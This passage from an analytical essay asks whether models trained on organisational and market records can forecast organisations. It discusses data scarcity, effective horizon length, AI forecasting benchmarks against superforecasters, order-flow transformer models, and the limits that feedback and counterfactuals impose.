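Even a complete archive would leave out much of how an organisation works. At about 2.5 spoken words per second, an hour-long meeting can contain 9,000 words, but its minutes may fill a single page. The minutes usually record the decision but not the objection that nearly stopped it. A manager's distrust of a supplier can affect a decision without coming up in a meeting. A model can work out what Yudkowsky and Soares's physics professor leaves unsaid by learning physics from other texts, but no other text explains why this manager distrusts that supplier.

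Most of what organisations do write down is private. The table compares books with the annual reports of companies listed on stock exchanges. It uses rough figures: 50,000 companies, 20 reports from each, 100,000 tokens per report or book, and Google's 2010 estimate of the number of books.

| | Number of sequences | Tokens in each | Tokens in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 130 million | 100,000 | 13 trillion |
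| Annual reports | 1 million | 100,000 | 100 billion |
| Company histories, each made up of 20 reports | 50,000 | 2 million | 100 billion |

Combining twenty reports from each company into one history adds no text and leaves a twentieth as many examples. The histories also overlap. Every company listed in 2008 went through the same financial crisis, so thousands of histories describe that one event from different angles and are not independent examples.

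Internal records are much scarcer. The best-known public archive of company email contains about half a million messages from about 150 people at Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. At 200 tokens per message, that is about 100 million tokens from less than 1% of the staff, and Enron was not a typical company. A firm could train a model on its own archive, but the archive would cover only that firm's history.

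### Effective horizon length

With so few examples, it matters how much data a model needs for each thing it learns. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, introduced a measure of this, called effective horizon length, while estimating how much computation it would take to train an AI system that transforms the economy. A task's effective horizon length is how much data a model has to process, on average, before it is clear whether a small change to the model made it better or worse at the task. Cotra measures it in subjective seconds, each roughly what a person would read, say or do in a second.

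In next-token prediction, the horizon can be as short as one token, because the next word immediately shows how good the prediction was. The horizon is longer when feedback is rare or noisy, when an action takes a long time to have its effects, or when rare situations matter a great deal. Cotra's formula is

training computation = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the computation the model uses per subjective second and H is the effective horizon length. The rest, K × P^α, is the number of lessons the model needs, which grows with its number of parameters P.

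Cotra applies this to a model with about 3 billion parameters that has to learn new video games as quickly as a person does. A person needs hours of play to get good at a game, so she assumes one lesson takes an hour. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, the model needs about 65 billion lessons, which would have cost roughly $200 million in 2020. If a lesson took one second, the same number of lessons would have cost about $60,000.

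The difference is larger for whole projects. Suppose a model needs a billion lessons to learn a skill. If each lesson takes one token, it needs a billion tokens, the length of 10,000 books. If it can tell whether it has improved only at the end of a project recorded in a million tokens, it needs 10¹⁵ tokens. That is a million times as many, and more than 70 times the length of all the books in the table. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* also points out that developers can't have a model practise founding a company or leading a political campaign a billion times a day.

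Training on historical records avoids the wait for outcomes, because a model can read a company's plan from 2010 and its accounts from 2020 a moment later. But evidence about whether plans were good is still scarce. Very few tokens in those records depend on the quality of the plan, and most teach the model things like what an invoice looks like. A defender of the extension argument could say that the model's horizon is still one token, since it learns something from every token, but little of what it learns is about whether the plan was good.

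### Do short lessons carry over to long tasks?

The extension argument avoids this problem only if skills that a model learns from short lessons also work over long periods. Cotra gives several reasons to expect that some will. When a model is trained to add numbers of many lengths, the general rules of arithmetic may be the easiest solution to learn, and they also work for longer numbers. People can reward behaviour that they expect to be useful later, as adults praise children for brushing their teeth. The long-term part of a skill may also be simple enough to learn from a few examples. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota played well with a horizon of about 2 minutes in games that last around 20, because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

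Cotra called the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty. In a simple model from her report, a share q of the training data goes to skills that take one second, the same share of the remaining data goes to skills that take ten seconds, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 80%, but 4.4 years if q is 20%. Her estimates of the computation needed for a transformative model also vary widely, from 10³¹ operations for a typical horizon of 32 seconds to 10³⁸ for a horizon of one year.

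The years since suggest that a good deal carries over to tasks of hours and days. Models can now do software projects that take a person about a working week, and no developer had a billion such projects to train them on. Cotra's report put human-level AI in the 2050s, which now looks too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the error mainly to algorithmic progress, which made training about three times as efficient each year, while Cotra had assumed a yearly gain of about 30%. The horizon assumptions mattered less to her date.

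Astral Codex Ten also argues that a system may not need time horizons of years to do valuable work, because most human projects take less than a year or consist of parts that do. A series of employees who each stay for less than a year can keep a long project going. This is a good argument about doing the work, but predicting how a company will fare still requires knowing how the parts affect one another.

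The evidence also comes mostly from software, where tests reveal mistakes long before a project ends. It can take years to find out whether a merger or a hiring policy was a good idea, and there is no comparable test in the meantime. Models have made much less progress on open-ended research, which also lacks such checks.

### Forecasting world events

A model can make predictions about an organisation without training on its records, by reasoning from the news and general knowledge. Forecasting tournaments test this by asking for the probability of events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in the training data. They usually use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores 0.09.

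ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. In 2024, the superforecasters clearly beat the best language model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that by late 2025 their lead had shrunk to 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of progress at the models' usual pace. In November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* reported that an AI system had matched superforecasters in a test on questions whose answers were already known.

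In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters on new questions. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and combines forecasts from several models. Its success therefore depends on much more than next-token prediction.

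The comparison has two weaknesses. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to adjust for newer AI systems having answered different questions. Half of the questions also come from prediction platforms, and forecasters can see the platform's estimate from ten days earlier. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) measured how much seeing the estimate helps, on an index where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. ForecastBench's baseline models scored about 52 without the estimate and 68 with it, while copying the estimate would have scored 71.

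Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids both problems by having ten professional forecasters answer the same new questions as the AI systems, or bots, and hiding their answers. The table shows how a team of the best bots scored against the professionals in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A score of 0 means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the professionals were more accurate.

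| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Neither of the 2026 differences is statistically significant. The best individuals were still human, with professionals in the top four places in the summer, but they took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, considers language models close to the best human forecasters. A year earlier, he had written that they couldn't compete.

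Some of these questions are about organisations, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. The spring questions covered events up to May, so the longest forecasts looked a few months ahead, and each was about a single fact. A company's records contain thousands of facts that depend on one another, and its plans may run for years. The results therefore support the extension argument's conclusion only over short periods. They give little support to premise 4, because the systems achieved them by learning from text about the world and looking up the news, without having to treat an organisation as one long sequence.

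### Models trained on market orders

Markets allow a more literal test, in which orders take the place of words. *TradeFM* (2026) describes a transformer with 524 million parameters, trained on more than 10 billion tokens of order flow from over 9,000 American stocks. Kronos (2025) instead learns from records of the opening, highest, lowest and closing prices and the trading volume in each period. MarS, which also models individual orders, forecasts price movements about a minute ahead by generating 128 possible continuations and counting how many end with the price higher, lower or unchanged.

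*Fine-Tuning an Order-Flow Foundation Model for Sub-Second Forecasting* (Shabashev, November 2026) tested how far ahead such a model can forecast. The model had 300 million parameters and learned from about two weeks of orders on two cryptocurrency exchanges. Each token represented one new or cancelled order and encoded its side (buy or sell), its approximate price and size, and the time since the previous order. After learning to predict the next order, the model was fine-tuned to predict changes in Bitcoin's price.

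The model beat standard methods at predicting the direction of the price 0.2 and 0.5 seconds ahead. Beyond a few seconds, the standard methods were as good or better. The predicted price changes were also smaller than the cost of trading on them, so the forecasts would mainly help someone who has to trade anyway decide when to do it.

The short reach is partly due to how quickly orders arrive. On one of the exchanges, the median rate for Bitcoin was 199 events per second, so the model's context of 1,024 tokens covered about five seconds. A context of 100,000 tokens, enough for a whole book, would cover a little over eight minutes. A family saga of that length can span decades, so the length of a sequence is a poor measure of how much time it covers.

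Shabashev also let the model generate orders by itself and ran them through a simulated exchange. Price swings were realistic in a typical run, but in a few runs persistent buying or selling moved the price much too far, which raised the overall volatility to about 15 times the real level. The problem got worse once a run continued past about five seconds. Versions of the model with a lower next-token loss didn't have fewer of these runs, so better prediction of the next order didn't make long simulations more realistic.

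### Investors' mistakes in language models

General language models have learned about markets mostly from what people write about them, and investors make predictable mistakes, such as expecting recent returns to continue. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, tested whether GPT-4o makes this mistake too. In each of 1,283 contests, they gave it the last 12 weekly returns of ten unnamed stocks and asked it to predict how the stocks would rank by return the following week. People had ranked the same stocks on a public website.

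Over periods this short, stocks that have just risen tend to fall back slightly. GPT-4o instead favoured recent winners, as people do, and the stocks it ranked higher tended to perform worse afterwards. The most effective remedy was to prompt the model to reflect on a well-known study of this mistake and then write its own instructions, which reduced the bias by about 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed similar patterns when they forecast the American stock market as a whole.

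GPT-4o's forecasts were also too optimistic and overconfident. Given ten years of a stock's monthly returns, it forecast an average return of 2.0% for the next month, but the actual average was 1.12%. Its 80% ranges contained the actual return only about 69% of the time, compared with 78% for ranges taken directly from the past returns. Newer models may do better, but the experiment shows how a model can predict investors' writing well and still forecast their returns poorly.

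### Simulated people and groups

A model could also predict an organisation by simulating its members. In 2024, researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and had a language model use the transcripts to predict each person's answers to a large social survey. It got about 69% of them right. When the people took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated about 81% of their answers, so the simulations were 85% as accurate as the people themselves. The simulations were less accurate at predicting how people would play games with real money.

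In another 2024 study, GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 survey experiments. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects, although it tended to overestimate the size of the effects.

These tests cover people answering alone, but an organisation depends on how people influence one another. Group simulations are harder to check. In 2023, researchers filled a small virtual town with 25 characters controlled by a language model, and the characters spread news and organised a party. People rated how believable the characters were, but there was no real town to compare them with.

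Simulated groups may also be too uniform. In Chen and colleagues' stock market test, GPT-4o's forecasts had a correlation of 0.74 with Claude's and 0.67 with Gemini's. If the traders in a simulated market all run on similar models, they may all make the same mistake, whereas some of real traders' mistakes cancel out.

### When conditions change

A model that learns from the past can fail when a new law, technology or competitor changes how an organisation or market works. *What Do Foundation Models for Market Microstructure Learn?* measured this in artificial markets whose rules were known exactly. A model trained on one set of market conditions had a loss of 3.57 nats per token under new conditions, where the best possible loss was 1.34. A model trained on the same amount of data from about 256 sets of conditions did almost as well as one trained on an unlimited variety. In another test,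 the conditions changed in the middle of a sequence, and the model adapted to them.

Training on varied conditions therefore addresses the objection, but history may not supply enough variety. The artificial markets could produce new conditions on demand, while the world has had only a few financial crises and pandemics on a modern scale. A general language model has some advantage because its training text covers many other periods and countries, and it can look up recent changes.

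Developers can also keep retraining on newer data. In Shabashev's experiment, using training data that ended 15 days closer to the test period lowered the loss by about 0.5 nats per order, while using almost four times as much data lowered it by 0.16. The extra data improved price forecasts more than the newer data did, but Shabashev compared only one pair of models for each effect, so this reversal may not be reliable.

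### Predictions that change what they predict

People respond to forecasts, unlike the weather. If a trusted forecaster predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If a company sees a forecast of poor sales, it may cut prices and sell more than predicted.

A public forecast can still be right if the forecaster allows for how people will react to it. Suppose a restaurant publishes how many guests it expects, and some people stay away when it sounds crowded. If the number who come is 120 minus half the forecast, then only 60 people come when the restaurant forecasts 120, but 80 come when it forecasts 80. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a self-consistent forecast exists under fairly general conditions.

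When people act on a model's forecasts, the model has to account for their reactions to forecast accurately. Records from before the model became influential contain no reactions to its forecasts, so it can't learn those reactions directly from these records. It could estimate them from how people responded to similar announcements, or its operators could keep the forecasts private. Neither approach helps much if many competing companies rely on the same model and all change their plans in the same week.

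### Competition for predictable profits

In financial markets, people have a strong incentive to trade on any pattern they find. If a model predicts that a $100 share will be worth $105 tomorrow, the model's owner will buy today, and so will anyone else who has worked it out. Their buying pushes the price towards $105 until little profit remains. A better model therefore makes prices harder to predict once other people have it too.

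Results from prediction markets fit this pattern. Dominus compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market estimates they had seen, and 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes a Financial Times test on American interest rate decisions in which an AI system only matched the market, and its written reasoning relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, says that they have consistently beaten the market on these decisions.

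Markets may still be partly predictable. Someone has to find a pattern before competition can remove it, and the first to do so can profit. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports claims from company founders that their AI systems make money on prediction markets and stock markets, although these are anecdotes from people with a commercial interest. A forecaster can also be excellent and still fail to beat the market, because the market price is itself a forecast that combines the judgments of many well-informed people.

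The objection is weaker for organisations. Nobody makes money by removing the pattern in a supermarket's bread orders, so the pattern can last for years. The objection matters again when organisations compete directly, because a company that learns that a rival can predict its bids will bid differently.

### What would have happened otherwise

Records show what happened after a decision, but not what would have happened after a different one. Suppose a supermarket chain raises the price of ice cream in hot weeks, when demand is highest. Its records will show high sales when prices are high. A model that predicts sales from prices will be accurate as long as managers keep setting prices this way. But if a manager raises the price in a cold week because the model associates high prices with high sales, sales will probably fall. More records of the same pricing habit wouldn't help, just as a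 longer recording of an object moving in a circle wouldn't reveal which force law applies.

Some records do contain the missing comparison. Online shops randomly show customers different prices or pages, and a model could learn from the results. Companies can't run this kind of test on a merger or a new head office, because each happens only once.

Simulation is another possible answer. *M3* (2026) combines a model that generates orders with a matching engine, the program that pairs buyers with sellers on an exchange. Its developers can add a large order that nobody placed, or remove much of the supply of shares, and simulate what follows. The exchange's rules determine exactly what happens to the added order. The other traders' responses still come from patterns in past data, so they may be wrong in a situation unlike any in that data.

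An organisation has no equivalent of the matching engine. If a simulated board rejects a merger that the real board approved, no fixed rules determine what the staff, customers and competitors do next, so a model has to infer all of their reactions.
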